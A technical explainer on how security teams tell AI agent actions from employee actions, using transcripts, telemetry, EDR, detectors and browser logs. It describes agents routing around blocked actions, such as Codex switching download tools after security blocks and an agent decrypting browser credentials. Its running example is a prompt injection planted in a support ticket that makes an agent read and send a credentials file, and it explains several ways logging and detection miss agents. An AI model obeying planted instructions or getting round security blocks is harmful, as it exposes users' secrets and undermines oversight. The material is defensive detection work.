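A company needs the Compliance API to get the ticket's text from Cowork. Claude Enterprise customers use this interface to retrieve conversations for legal and security reviews. It did not originally cover Cowork. According to an unofficial guide, Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, the audit logs then recorded that someone had used Cowork but not what the session contained. In summer 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced beta access to sessions from Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, and from Claude Code in the terminal and desktop app. Anthropic still labelled this content a beta in August. The current reference page, Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, has no such label and covers several more products, including add-ins for Microsoft and Google office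 software.

For a session on an employee's computer, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers. The transcript contains the employee's prompts, the agent's replies, the tool calls and the text of their results. In Dana's case, a reviewer would find the ticket with its hidden paragraph, followed directly by the agent's call to read `credentials.txt`. No other record described so far shows the instruction and the action together.

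Several kinds of session remain outside the Compliance API:

- Claude Code sessions that use an API key from the Claude Console, or that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.
- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud.
- Local sessions under a zero data retention agreement.
- Sessions that ended before the company's capture began.

Organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, get local transcripts only from Cowork and Claude Code. Customers on the Team plan can export telemetry, but session transcripts require the Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* excludes public sector organisations on the Enterprise plan.

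A transcript can also lack the text that hijacked the agent. By default, the API cuts each text entry in a tool result at 10,000 bytes, so an instruction near the end of a long document is missing unless the reviewer requests a higher limit, up to about 1 MiB. Images, PDFs and web search results appear only as placeholders. The transcript also omits the descriptions of the agent's tools, where an attacker can hide instructions too. In all these cases, a reviewer would see the agent open a credentials file for no visible reason and could mistake the hijacking for overreach.

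### OpenAI, Microsoft and Claude Code compared

OpenAI offers two similar kinds of record for Codex, its coding agent. The first is an OpenTelemetry export, which is off by default and redacts the text of prompts unless the company chooses otherwise, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Unlike Cowork's export, it includes a snippet of each tool's output, which might contain part of a planted instruction. It also labels each approval as coming from the user or from configuration. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) records a change to the Codex code that adds a third label for approvals by an automated reviewer.

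As a protection, Codex normally runs without network access on a developer's computer. Without that access, the command-line version cannot export its events to the collector, so the company has to allow that one destination.

The second kind of record comes from OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform, for organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes log files that nobody can alter and that become available within minutes. OpenAI's *Governance* lists Codex prompts, responses, users, times and models among their contents. Elastic, which makes a tool for importing these files into its SIEM, also lists Codex tool calls, the requests ChatGPT sends to connected applications and the items those applications return. OpenAI keeps the files for up to 30 days, so a company that wants a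 longer history has to copy them before they are deleted.

Microsoft 365 Copilot writes an audit record of each interaction to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. In the format that Microsoft documented in 2025, the record lists the user, the application, and the files and messages that Copilot opened, and includes a flag for content in which Microsoft detected planted instructions. It doesn't include the text of the prompt or answer, which investigators retrieve separately through eDiscovery, the search tools that companies use for legal cases.

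| Record | Prompts | Tool calls | Approvals | Delay | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork telemetry | Optional | Outcomes; arguments optional | Yes | Real-time stream | Team or Enterprise |
| Claude Code telemetry | Optional | Outcomes; arguments and results optional | Yes | Continuous export | No particular plan |
| Anthropic Compliance API | Yes | Calls and text results | No field | Typically minutes | Enterprise |
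| Codex telemetry | Optional | Outcomes and output snippets | Yes | Sent in batches | None stated |
| OpenAI Compliance Logs Platform | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Minutes | Enterprise or Edu |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit (2025 format) | Separate search | Files and messages opened | No field | Often an hour or more | Microsoft 365 with Purview Audit |

For Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, the records that reliably contain conversations have no documented approval field, and the telemetry that records approvals omits prompts by default. An investigator needs both records to learn what Dana asked and whether she approved the message. Anthropic includes the same account identifier in both of its records so that analysts can match them.

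### Four places to capture a session

Besides using the vendor's export, a company can capture sessions by collecting session files from employees' computers, putting a gateway between the agent and its tools, or attaching its own programs to the agent through hooks.

Vendor exports are the easiest to collect across a large company, and they can include cloud sessions that never run on an employee's computer. But the vendor decides what they contain. Anthropic, for example, briefly offered a `safety_event` in Claude Code that recorded which check had refused a call, then stopped sending it. A detection rule built on that event would have stopped firing. Compliance logs also arrive after the action, so a company can use them to observe a session but not to block it, as Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* points out.

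Session files may preserve an instruction that the exported telemetry left out. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the computer, along with companion files that include tool results, and Codex can save transcripts too. But Claude Code deletes its files after 30 days by default, and Anthropic warns that their format can change with any release, which would break software that reads them. Anyone working under Dana's account can also edit or delete session files, including her agent if it can run commands.

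A gateway relays calls between an agent and its MCP servers, and can record the full arguments and results of each call on a machine the agent does not control. But it does not receive Dana's request or her approvals, and it misses calls to tools built into the agent. In the running example, a gateway would record the ticket and the outgoing message but not the `Read` call that opened the credentials file. Claude Code can attach a trace identifier to its web requests to MCP servers, so an analyst can match a gateway's records to the prompt that was in progress.

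Some companies may prefer a gateway between the agent and the language model. Each request to the model contains the earlier conversation and tool results, so the gateway could record almost the whole session. Anthropic offers a related control called inference hooks, which it says sends every prompt from Claude chat, Cowork or Claude Code to a server chosen by the customer's security team. The server allows or refuses each prompt before Claude answers.

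Ordinary hooks are programs that an agent product runs at fixed points in a session. Claude Code runs them before and after nearly every tool call and passes them details of the call. A hook that runs before a call can also block it. In a product with such hooks, one could have stopped the agent from reading the credentials file, whereas a gateway could have stopped only the message that followed. However, hooks run on the employee's computer, and some hook failures let the call go ahead. Claude Code counts these failures in its telemetry, so a company can check for them.

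When an agent runs a script, hooks and tool events record the command that started it but not the files the script opens. EDR on the employee's computer can record some of that file activity.

A full transcript is the best single source for reconstructing Dana's case because it contains her request, the ticket and the three calls in order. Preventing the theft requires a hook or a gateway, since a transcript is available too late to stop it.

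### Whether a product's log can be trusted

An investigator might distrust these logs because they come from the agent under investigation. If the agent has been acting for an attacker, its record of what it did may be false.

The program around the language model writes the events. When a tool finishes, the program creates a `tool_result`, so a hijacked model cannot suppress the event just by leaving it out of its reply. The model does write the reply, so if the agent tells Dana that it only read the ticket, the transcript proves that it said this, but not that the statement is true. The same applies to any explanation a model gives for its own commands.

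Claude Code is easier to interfere with because it runs on the employee's computer. It ignores a code repository's attempts to redirect telemetry to another collector, but a repository can still switch off an export unless the company's managed settings, or certain other settings, fix that option. A developer who downloads a malicious repository could therefore lose the log of what it made the agent do. Companies can prevent this by centrally setting both the destination and the type of export.

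Server-side transcripts are harder to erase, since Anthropic records them as requests arrive. But the computer still supplies much of their content. When it sends an earlier agent reply that Anthropic cannot match to one it recorded, the transcript labels the message `client_asserted`, meaning nobody has verified who wrote it. Anthropic also cautions that a transcript covers only the exchange with Claude, so it omits anything that happened on the computer but didn't reach Anthropic's servers.

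The best protection is to compare product logs with records that the agent product does not produce. OpenAI describes how it does this internally in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026). When endpoint software reports suspicious activity by Codex, OpenAI uses a separate AI agent to examine the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any network blocks. That agent passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the activity was expected, a mistake or something to escalate. OpenAI doesn't report how often the analysis is right.

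The same comparison helps show who opened Dana's file. If the file store has a read at 09:14:07 and Cowork has a matching `tool_result`, records from two separate systems indicate that the agent opened it. If Cowork has no matching event, Dana may have opened the file herself, a thief may have used stolen credentials, or the export may have failed. An investigator has to rule out a failed export before treating the missing event as evidence that the agent didn't open the file.

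### The cost of keeping prompts

Text capture creates a new store of sensitive material. Anthropic does not mask credentials or personal data in transcripts, so the transcript of Dana's hijack would include the contents of `credentials.txt`. The company would then have a second copy of the stolen passwords, which more people might be able to read. Changing the passwords after the incident removes much of the danger, but there is no similar fix for customer records and private messages.

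Companies differ in how much they collect, and one company may have different policies for different purposes. OpenAI redacts Codex prompts by default and advises customers to keep them redacted unless their policies explicitly permit storage, but its own security team turns prompt logging on. In *feat(otel): safe tracing*, a change to the Codex code, Lin calls this internal security telemetry "intentionally content-rich" and says it includes tool arguments, outputs and MCP data.

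The size of a log depends on how it records the conversation. Suppose a session makes 40 requests to the model and each adds 5 KB to the conversation. A transcript that stores each addition once needs 40 × 5 = 200 KB. Claude Code can instead save every raw request, each of which contains the whole conversation so far. That takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 KB, about twenty times as much, and most of it is duplicate text.

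Anthropic keeps local session transcripts for six years by default, but a company can choose another period, as short as 30 days. The same period applies to the whole organisation, so a department that needs short retention sets the limit for everyone. Short retention reduces the harm from a leak, but it can destroy evidence before anyone knows to look for it. In the Australian medicines case, the agency learned of the intrusion after twelve weeks, when a 30-day archive would have held nothing relevant.

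Employees also have reason to care who reads these records. They tell assistants about unfinished work, disputes with colleagues and sometimes their health, and may assume that a chat that looks private is private. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* explains that a PIN on a locked chat controls access within ChatGPT but does not keep the messages out of the company's compliance logs. If staff move work to personal accounts in response, the company loses the record, because Anthropic captures local sessions only while employees use their Enterprise accounts.

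A company can limit the intrusion by sending only metadata to the SIEM and letting a named group of people read transcripts only during an investigation. It has to switch on transcript capture beforehand, since Anthropic cannot recreate local sessions from a period when capture was off. With only metadata, the SIEM's rules could flag an unusual sequence of tool calls in Dana's session, but they could not compare those calls with her request for a summary.

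## Telling agent from human activity on the employee's computer

An agent product's log helps only if the product keeps one and the company knows that an employee is using it. EDR depends on neither condition, because it records what programs on the computer do, whoever made them. An investigator can usually learn four things from it:

- which processes (running programs) were active, what command started each one, and which parent process launched it
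- which process created, changed or moved a file, and in some products which process read it
- which process connected to which network address
- which account and login session each process belonged to

Following each process back to its parent produces a process tree. Suppose Cowork reaches the ticket system and the messaging service through two small MCP servers that it starts on Dana's computer. A simplified tree of the hijack might look like this:

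```
explorer.exe  (the Windows desktop)      account=dana
├── winword.exe                          account=dana  08:52:10 started
└── claude.exe                           account=dana  09:14:07 reads credentials.txt
    ├── node.exe  ticket-server          account=dana  09:14:03 connects to ticket system
    └── node.exe  message-server         account=dana  09:14:10 connects to messaging service
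```

If Dana had opened the file herself, the read would probably appear under a program such as Notepad. Here it appears under `claude.exe`, which is good evidence that the agent opened it. The program's name is the only evidence, because every line has the same account and Windows treats the agent like any other program Dana started. *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026), by the consultancy Security Risk Advisors (SRA), points out that Microsoft's EDR product, Defender, has no field that marks an event as the work of an AI.

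The tree also leaves out the reason for each action. *ADR* (2026), which describes a detection system for company agents, notes that EDR records an agent's file write but not the prompt that led to it. Like the file store's log, the tree doesn't show whether an agent was following the employee's instructions or had been hijacked.

### Where the process tree loses the agent

A desktop agent can work through other applications by moving the mouse and typing. When Cowork edits a document this way, the process that changes the file is `winword.exe`, and its parent may be the Windows desktop, just as when Dana opens Word. DTEX's *i³ Threat Advisory* examines an open-source agent that turned written tasks into simulated clicks and keystrokes. Its work in File Explorer and Notepad looked the same as a user's, including the parent process. The remaining clue was that the agent's launcher had started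 Python. DTEX, which sells insider-threat monitoring, attributes to the agent everything that happened until the Python process ended. That attribution is reasonable when an agent takes over the screen, but weaker when it works in the background while the user keeps working.

An agent may also write a script today that Dana, or a scheduled task, runs tomorrow under a different parent process, so the chain of parent processes no longer leads back to the agent. *Agent-Warden* (2026) proposes tracking the agent's influence through files in the operating system's kernel. When a process under an agent's influence writes a file, the file inherits a mark, and any process that later reads the file inherits it too. The mark would link the script to the agent even when it runs the next day. It would also spread to Dana's word processor when she opened a report the agent had drafted, so it shows that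 an agent influenced a process, not that the agent controlled it.

Virtual machines are a third difficulty, because EDR on the main system records the program that runs the virtual machine but not the programs inside it. Cowork uses a virtual machine, so a real process tree would be less complete than Dana's. A company can recover some of the missing detail by also collecting records from inside the virtual machine.

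Security vendors disagree about how serious these gaps are. In *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026), SentinelOne's product chief says that conventional EDR gives no view of activity inside agent platforms. SentinelOne sells a product that links prompts to the actions that follow. SRA, by contrast, values EDR because its record of events doesn't depend on the agent vendor's account. EDR can also show actions that aren't mentioned in the prompts.

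*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a demonstration by the EDR maker CrowdStrike in which Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository. The plugin set up a local MCP server that stole credentials on every tool call. Nobody had manipulated the model, so a tool that checked only prompts would have found nothing wrong. CrowdStrike says its endpoint sensor caught the theft.

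The simplest way to tell an agent's activity from an employee's is to give the agent its own account or computer. Microsoft (2026) advises companies that want to try OpenClaw, an agent that users host themselves, to run it only on an isolated machine with dedicated credentials. This is meant to limit damage, but it also makes the agent's actions easy to identify, because no employee works on that machine. However, the agent is much less convenient without access to the employee's own files and applications.

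### Finding agents that nobody approved

An analyst who doesn't know that Dana has an agent may not look for one. According to CrowdStrike, a Fortune 500 customer that turned on agent discovery in August 2026 found 18,000 agents active on its computers and had approved 300 of them. Columbus notes that the company would not say how many of the other 17,700 were "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without permission. The figures also cover only one customer of a company launching an agent-security product, so they are weak evidence about companies in general.

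Such counts depend on what a vendor treats as one agent. Microsoft Defender counts each type of agent once per user on each computer. If Dana runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender lists one agent. A product that counted running copies could report 15.

Microsoft Defender's discovery feature, still in preview, recognises more than 20 types of agent (Shteinberg, 2026, *The next frontier in endpoint security*). For each one, Microsoft lists details such as the user, the related process, the MCP servers and whether the agent approves its own actions. According to Microsoft, a separate Microsoft service inspects internet traffic and labels an agent "managed" if the employer has registered it in Entra Agent ID and "shadow" if it has not.

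Product lists work well for Claude Code or Cursor. They work badly for an agent that an employee has written, which may be a few dozen lines of Python that call a language model and run the commands it suggests. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, compared the traces of the two on one Windows computer:

| Evidence | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program identity | `claude.exe` | Only `python.exe` |
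| Programs it started | Two command shells | One command shell |
| Network | Connection to Anthropic | Connection to Anthropic |
| Installation | Editor extension, software package, launcher | None |
| Configuration | Folders in the user's profile | None |
| History | Recent activity in its project folder | None |

The home-made agent leaves two useful traces, the command shell (a program that runs typed commands) and the connection. Both disappear when the agent stops.

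### Behavioural twins

Detection based on behaviour instead of product names can mistake developer tools for agents. A program that holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages could be an agent, but many developer tools do the same. A package installer, for example, downloads software over an encrypted connection and runs setup commands through a shell.

Canale and Soulis turn this objection into a short proof. They describe a running program *p* by two sets of features:

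x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

For a program *p*, β(p) is the set of its behavioural features, such as the shape of its process tree and the number and timing of its connections. The set ι(p) contains any names that identify the software or the service it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give the same result for both, so f(a) = f(b). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin.

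Ordinary automation can easily look like an agent. If a script contacts a language model every few seconds and sends commands to a shell, replacing the model's address with that of a software package index turns it into ordinary automation with the same process tree and pattern of connections.

The proof doesn't show how often real programs behave identically. A language model sends its answer in a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run a command soon after an answer ends. A detector that measured these behaviours might separate agents from other automation. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this possibility and leave it for future work. Their experiments test simpler rules that use only process trees and the presence of connections.

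Identity alone is not enough either, because a chat program and an agent can both connect to the same model. Canale and Soulis therefore combine the two in their open-source program, Agent Detector, which looks for a process that is connected to a known model service and has a shell or script interpreter among its children or grandchildren. It also uses evidence that remains after the process ends, such as installed software, settings that direct a program to a model service, and Windows' own history of what has run. Its catalogue lists 39 tools and has 184 entries for the addresses of AI services.

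Agent Detector is designed to scan each laptop once an hour. It does not read prompts or documents, and does not block anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge. The results are still sensitive because the hourly findings form a timeline of when someone works with an agent.

### A test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis tested the program five times on each of 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads. The synthetic agents contacted real services with invalid keys, so no model replied. Most kept a connection and a shell open throughout. The AI components were software that is not an agent on its own, such as an MCP server with no model attached.

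Three of the harmless workloads closely resembled agents in the test. Five were ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a package or copying a code repository. The last was a loop of commands that inherited a setting for an AI service but did not use it.

Each test case ran for 8 seconds before a 24-second observation period, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. Canale and Soulis compared it with a list of known program names and two behavioural rules. The narrower rule flagged a script interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its children or grandchildren. The broader rule flagged any program with those features. An agent counted as found if the detector caught it in most of the five runs:

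| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 69% | 75% |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Precision is the share of alerts that were correct, and recall is the share of agents found. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation. Outside the staged cases, the broader rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and the Windows desktop. Agent Detector found all three AI components, which the table leaves out.

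The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Agent Detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and it found 11 when Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights. They had also fixed the program using five of the 21 agent and harmless cases on which it was then scored. An earlier version wrongly flagged the command loop, and a later one missed four agents whose providers share network addresses with other sites.

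The numbers also depend on which cases the researchers chose. If they had included one twin instead of three, the narrower rule would have had two false positives, and its precision would have been 82% (9/11) instead of 69%. The absence of false alarms on nine harmless workloads also doesn't establish that false alarms are rare. Even if those workloads were a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate would extend up to 34%.

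A test on one workstation can show that a method fails. One twin is enough to prove that a rule confuses agents with other programs, and Canale and Soulis built three. The test can't measure how many agents a company would find or how many employees would receive a mistaken notice, so they propose measuring both in a silent trial across a group of employees.

### Evidence that expires within minutes

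Agent Detector must identify the service behind each connection, but Windows lists only a numeric address. The address may not identify the provider, because many AI providers use content-delivery networks, whose servers are shared by unrelated websites. The program therefore checks the DNS cache, where Windows temporarily stores recently looked-up domain names and their addresses. If the computer has just looked up OpenAI's domain name and received a certain address, a connection to that address is probably to OpenAI.

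The cache entry can expire while the connection stays open. In each of three repetitions, Canale and Soulis ran agents that connected to four providers and scanned them every 15 seconds for six minutes. All 12 agents stayed connected throughout, but only 168 of the 288 scans could identify the provider, and none could after 295 seconds. For Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq, the evidence lasted between two and five minutes. For OpenAI, it lasted 55 seconds in one repetition and 10 seconds in another, and no scan detected it in the third.

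An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open to such a provider. Anthropic is easier to recognise because it publishes address ranges used only for its service. Half of the synthetic agents connected to Anthropic, so a company whose employees mainly use other providers would probably get worse results than those in the test.

Real agents also pause, and a scan can miss them when they do. Canale and Soulis ran one that called a model every ten seconds, closed its connection five seconds after each call and started a brief shell each time. They scanned it with Agent Detector 40 times at random moments over about seven minutes. The tool reported the agent in 15 scans (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). Only four scans caught the connection and a shell together, the combination that distinguishes an agent from a chat program. This agent used Anthropic's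 recognisable addresses, but a similar one on a shared network would be harder to find.

EDR could avoid much of this problem by recording events as they happen. If it logs each name lookup with the process that made it, the evidence remains after the cache entry has gone. However, continuous recording produces far more data than an hourly scan. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule to detect a process that looks up a model service and then starts a shell, but did not test it.

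Agent Detector would miss some agents even with better timing. It cannot recognise a model service that is missing from its catalogue, detect activity inside virtual machines, or follow agents that run in the cloud. Canale and Soulis designed it for employees who are not trying to hide anything, and recommend network and application controls for those who are.

### Scoring a single action

Agent Detector can establish that an agent was active on Dana's computer. It doesn't say who changed a particular file while both she and the agent were working. SRA's *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026) tackles that question for Cowork with a set of searches over Defender's records. Each search adds points for signs of the agent, subtracts points for signs of background activity, and limits the total to between 0 and 100. The published formula sorts events into five buckets:

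| Bucket | Score | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI, local | 90–100 | The agent's own process probably acted |
| Direct AI, network | 80–89, with a network signal | The agent contacted an AI vendor or Microsoft 365 |
| AI-mediated | 50–79, or 80–89 without a network signal | Another program acted on a file the agent had used |
| Weak / review | 30–49 | Too little evidence to decide |
| Background | Below 30 | Updates and other system activity |

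The read of `credentials.txt` is easy to attribute to the agent. The process is called `claude.exe` (35 points), its publisher is Anthropic (30), and it is one of the processes that the search treats as clear evidence of Cowork (40). The total is 105, which the formula caps at 100. The score would be 100 whether the agent was following instructions from Dana or from the planted ticket.

The AI-mediated bucket covers the cases where Cowork operates Word, Chrome or another ordinary program. Suppose Dana asks Cowork to correct a report. Cowork starts at 10:00 and reads the file straight away, and at 10:03 Word saves a changed version. The folder is one that Cowork's starting command gave it permission to use. The save would score as follows:

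| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Claude read the same file within the last 30 minutes | 25 |
| Same account and login session as an active Claude session | 15 |
| Folder matches the access given to Cowork | 15 |
| Less than 5 minutes since a clear sign of Cowork | 20 |
| Deductions for background activity | 0 |
| **Total** | **75** |

A score of 75 correctly puts the event in the AI-mediated bucket. But if Dana had made the change herself at 10:03, every row and the total would be the same. A change she made at 10:20 would still score 60, because only the timing points would fall, from 20 to 5. By 10:40 the file would also have passed the 30-minute limit, leaving 35 points and a "weak / review" label.

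SRA accepts that the model cannot always tell a person from an agent in such cases, and advises against automatic alerts for AI-mediated events. It considers the two "direct" buckets reliable enough for alerts, but the published points give some reason to doubt this. A process that both handles a file and uses the network gets another 20 points, and Word might do both when it saves to cloud storage. If the search counted that signal, the score for the 10:03 save would rise to 95 and the save would become "Direct AI, local", even if Dana had made the change. A company would need to check which signals each search adds before relying on the label.

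The deductions can cause false negatives. A program on SRA's list of noisy background processes loses 60 points, and activity in the system's own session loses 50. SRA called the false positive rate without these deductions "ugly", but it doesn't report the rate before or after adding them. Agent activity that passes through a background program could end up in the bucket that analysts never see.

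SRA's consultants offer help with using the model, and their post gives no error rate. A score of 75 does not mean that an agent was responsible in 75% of such cases. To test the scores, a company could have volunteers record when they and their agents edit files, then count how often each bucket is right. It would have to repeat the test as Cowork changes, because the searches depend on words in Cowork's commands. SRA recommends checking those words every quarter, and other agents need their own word lists.

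### Harmless agents that set off attack rules

AI agents are now setting off the rules that security teams already use to detect suspicious behaviour on employees' computers. The security company Intezer (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts and found that roughly 73,000, or 0.43%, were related to AI. Their monthly number rose by 685% between February and June.

In *When AI agents look like attackers*, the security company Sophos examined seven days of records from Windows computers in June 2026 for events resulting from the actions of coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Among rules that block an action, 56.2% of hits concerned access to credentials and 28.8% concerned the execution of programs or commands. Sophos counted machines rather than events, so an agent that repeatedly tried a blocked command on one computer did not dominate the results.

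These percentages describe the mix of blocked actions. They don't show how often agents set off a rule, because Sophos does not report how many computers ran agents without setting one off. Sophos also did not confirm with users that each action was harmless. It judged most of its examples from the commands and their context, and did not determine the purpose of some.

The largest group of credential hits came from a rule against decrypting passwords and other secrets stored by a browser. In one case, Claude Code was using GStack, a popular add-on for automating a browser, and GStack used PowerShell, a Windows command tool, to decrypt the data. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign, but thinks the rule should have fired. In another, Claude closed the user's browser processes and ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials. A command in the same activity listed the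 logins saved in Windows.

In one case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official Python website using `certutil`, a Windows tool that attackers also use to fetch malware. Sophos blocked the first attempt and another a second later. About ten minutes later, Codex tried several more variations, then switched to another Windows tool, `bitsadmin`, which Sophos also blocked. Analysts have traditionally taken this kind of switch as a sign of a human attacker at the keyboard, since a simple malicious script would just fail.

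Sophos also has silent rules, which record behaviour without blocking it. Their largest categories were evading defences (38.5%) and communication with a possible attacker's server (34.0%). Much of this came from ordinary network calls and the way agents start other programs. Elastic found similar overlap on a Mac, where a Claude Code session opened a tunnel to the internet and set it to keep running. The session's steps appeared as normal process, file and network events under a coding agent.

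### Which rules to tune

A rule is a good candidate for tuning when it detects a style common among attackers but the underlying action is safe. For example, Sophos has a rule, more than five years old, that detects PowerShell commands disguised with a particular kind of text formatting. Agents now write commands in a similar format for harmless reasons, and Sophos has narrowed the rule.

Other rules detect actions that are dangerous whoever performs them. Sophos includes among these decrypting browser credentials, listing saved logins, writing to the Windows startup folder, and trying one download tool after another. In the startup folder case, Cursor tried to add a script whose purpose Sophos could not determine. A company can keep blocking these actions and give developers an approved way to do the same work, such as an internal source for Python installers.

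Exempting everything that runs under `claude.exe` would be a mistake, because Dana's agent keeps the same name and publisher after the hijack and the exemption would also cover an outsider's commands. A safer exception would specify the agent, the exact tool it runs and the expected destination, and apply only to a rule that the company has examined. Even then, an instruction planted in a web page could lead the agent to misuse an approved tool. The team might reasonably lower the alert's priority but continue to block the action.

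Keeping these rules might not expose the hijacking of Dana's agent. The agent reads a plain text file and sends a message through a service she has connected, which looks less like an attack than the harmless Codex session does. It doesn't decrypt a password store, add a startup program or have trouble with a download.

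## What browser records show when an agent does the browsing

EDR usually records a browser as one program, whether a person or an agent is using it. Suppose Dana gives the support ticket to a browser agent instead of Cowork. The hidden paragraph contains instructions to open `credentials.txt` in the file store's web application, copy the contents and paste them into a form on an outside site. Every step takes place in a browser where Dana is already signed in, so the file store again logs only her name.

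### How an agent controls a browser

Some agents are part of the browser. Auto browse, a feature of Google's Gemini assistant in Chrome, works in the browser's own tabs and, with the user's permission, can sign in to sites using Google's password manager, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*. Chrome carries out the agent's clicks, so it can distinguish them from Dana's. A website can't easily tell them apart, because the requests come from her usual browser with her usual cookies, the data that keeps her signed in.

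Other agents work through a browser extension. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes one that lets Codex use sites where the employee has signed in, such as Gmail or Salesforce. At installation, Chrome may ask the employee to let the extension read and change data on all websites and use the page debugger. Chrome marks a click as untrusted (`isTrusted` is false) when an extension simulates it by running a script in the page, and the site's code can read this mark. But if the extension sends the click through the debugger, Chrome marks it as trusted, just like a click from the employee's mouse.

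A program outside the browser can use the same debugging interface, the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), to load an address, click at a point on the page or retrieve the page's text. A browser under standard automation sets a flag, `navigator.webdriver`, that sites can read, but a program can start the browser so that the flag stays off. EDR may be more useful here because its process records can include the command that opens the debugging port.

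An agent can also take screenshots, use its model to choose where to click, and move the mouse through the operating system. The browser then receives ordinary mouse and keyboard input.

All these methods use a browser on Dana's computer, but some agents can switch to one on the vendor's servers. Gemini Spark, another Google assistant, can browse through a user's Chrome and asks for confirmation before each task that involves the web. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that if the user presses Stop, Gemini may continue the task in a remote browser. The company's Chrome logs wouldn't cover pages visited there, so an investigator shouldn't assume that the task ended when Dana pressed Stop.

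| Method | What the browser can observe | What the company's proxy can observe | What the visited site can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the browser | Which steps the agent took | Requests from Dana's computer | Dana's usual browser and login |
| Extension | The extension and some of its activity | Requests from Dana's computer | Simulated clicks, unless they go through the debugger |
| Debugging interface | Commands from another program | Requests from Dana's computer | An automation flag, if the browser sets it |
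| Mouse and screen | Ordinary input | Requests from Dana's computer | Ordinary input, perhaps with unusual timing |
| Remote browser | Nothing on Dana's computer | A connection to the vendor | A request from the vendor's network |

A network proxy, a server that relays employees' web traffic, can log the names of sites and the amount of data transferred without decrypting the traffic. With decryption, it can also log full addresses and the text that an agent submits through a form on an outside site. An ordinary web request does not show whether a person or an agent clicked. The logs may show the agent sending page text or screenshots to its model between page loads, but an employee who asks a chatbot about each page she reads could produce a similar pattern.

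### Chrome Enterprise's log fields

Companies that manage Chrome centrally can collect security events from it. Google's *Chrome log events*, as it stood on 6 May 2026, lists events such as visits to unsafe sites, reused passwords, malware transfers and extension installations. The log is not a complete browsing history, so Chrome may report nothing when Dana's agent opens an ordinary ticket.

The paste into the outside form has a better chance of appearing. If the company pays for Chrome Enterprise Premium and has a data protection rule that recognises passwords, Chrome could report a "Sensitive data transfer". These are the fields an investigator would probably look at first:

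| Field | Likely value in Dana's case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Sensitive data transfer | Whether the data arrived, because Chrome logs attempted uploads |
| Trigger type | Web content upload | Who or what performed the action |
| URL | Address of the outside form | Why the browser went there |
| Source | Address of the page with the credentials | Who or what copied the text |
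| Profile user | Dana's Chrome account | Whether Dana or an agent was using it |
| Device user | Dana's account on the computer | Whether Dana or an agent was using it |
| Web app signed-in account | Her account in the web application, if it is a Google account | Whether Dana or an agent was using it |
| User agent | Dana's browser and its version | Whether an agent controlled the browser |

The May list has no attribute that marks an action as an AI agent's. "User agent" is a standard line of text that identifies the browser, not an AI agent. Google defines "Trigger type" as the user action that caused the event, and its example values all name types of action, such as printing a page or downloading a file.

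An agent's login can also look like an employee's. Chrome can report successful logins to domains the company chooses, if its password manager is on. If auto browse uses the password manager to sign in to the file store, the event would carry Dana's name, just as it would if she had started the login herself.

The data protection events might also miss text that the agent types, such as the credentials it reads and enters into the form, because they cover content that someone uploads, downloads, prints or pastes. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that Chrome Enterprise Premium inspects agents' data flows in real time, but does not specify which agent actions produce a log event.

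A company can test whether its browser records distinguish an agent from an employee by having each perform the same harmless task in a managed browser, once with pasted text and once with typed text. If the exported events differ only in their times and identifiers, the SIEM cannot distinguish the two. The test is worth repeating because a new browser release could add a field, and Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* announced releases every two weeks from September 2026.

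The same test works for Microsoft's Edge and for enterprise browsers, which vendors design around central control. Edge shares much of its code with Chrome, but its logging is separate, so results from one don't apply to the other.

### What extension telemetry adds

Extension telemetry may be Chrome's best evidence of an agent. When an administrator turns it on, Chrome records when an extension opens, changes or closes a tab, reads cookies or contacts another computer. It also records the file names and hashes of extensions that did not come from Google's store. If the log shows the Codex extension opening a tab at 09:14:07 and the file store shows a read in the same second, the agent probably made that read.

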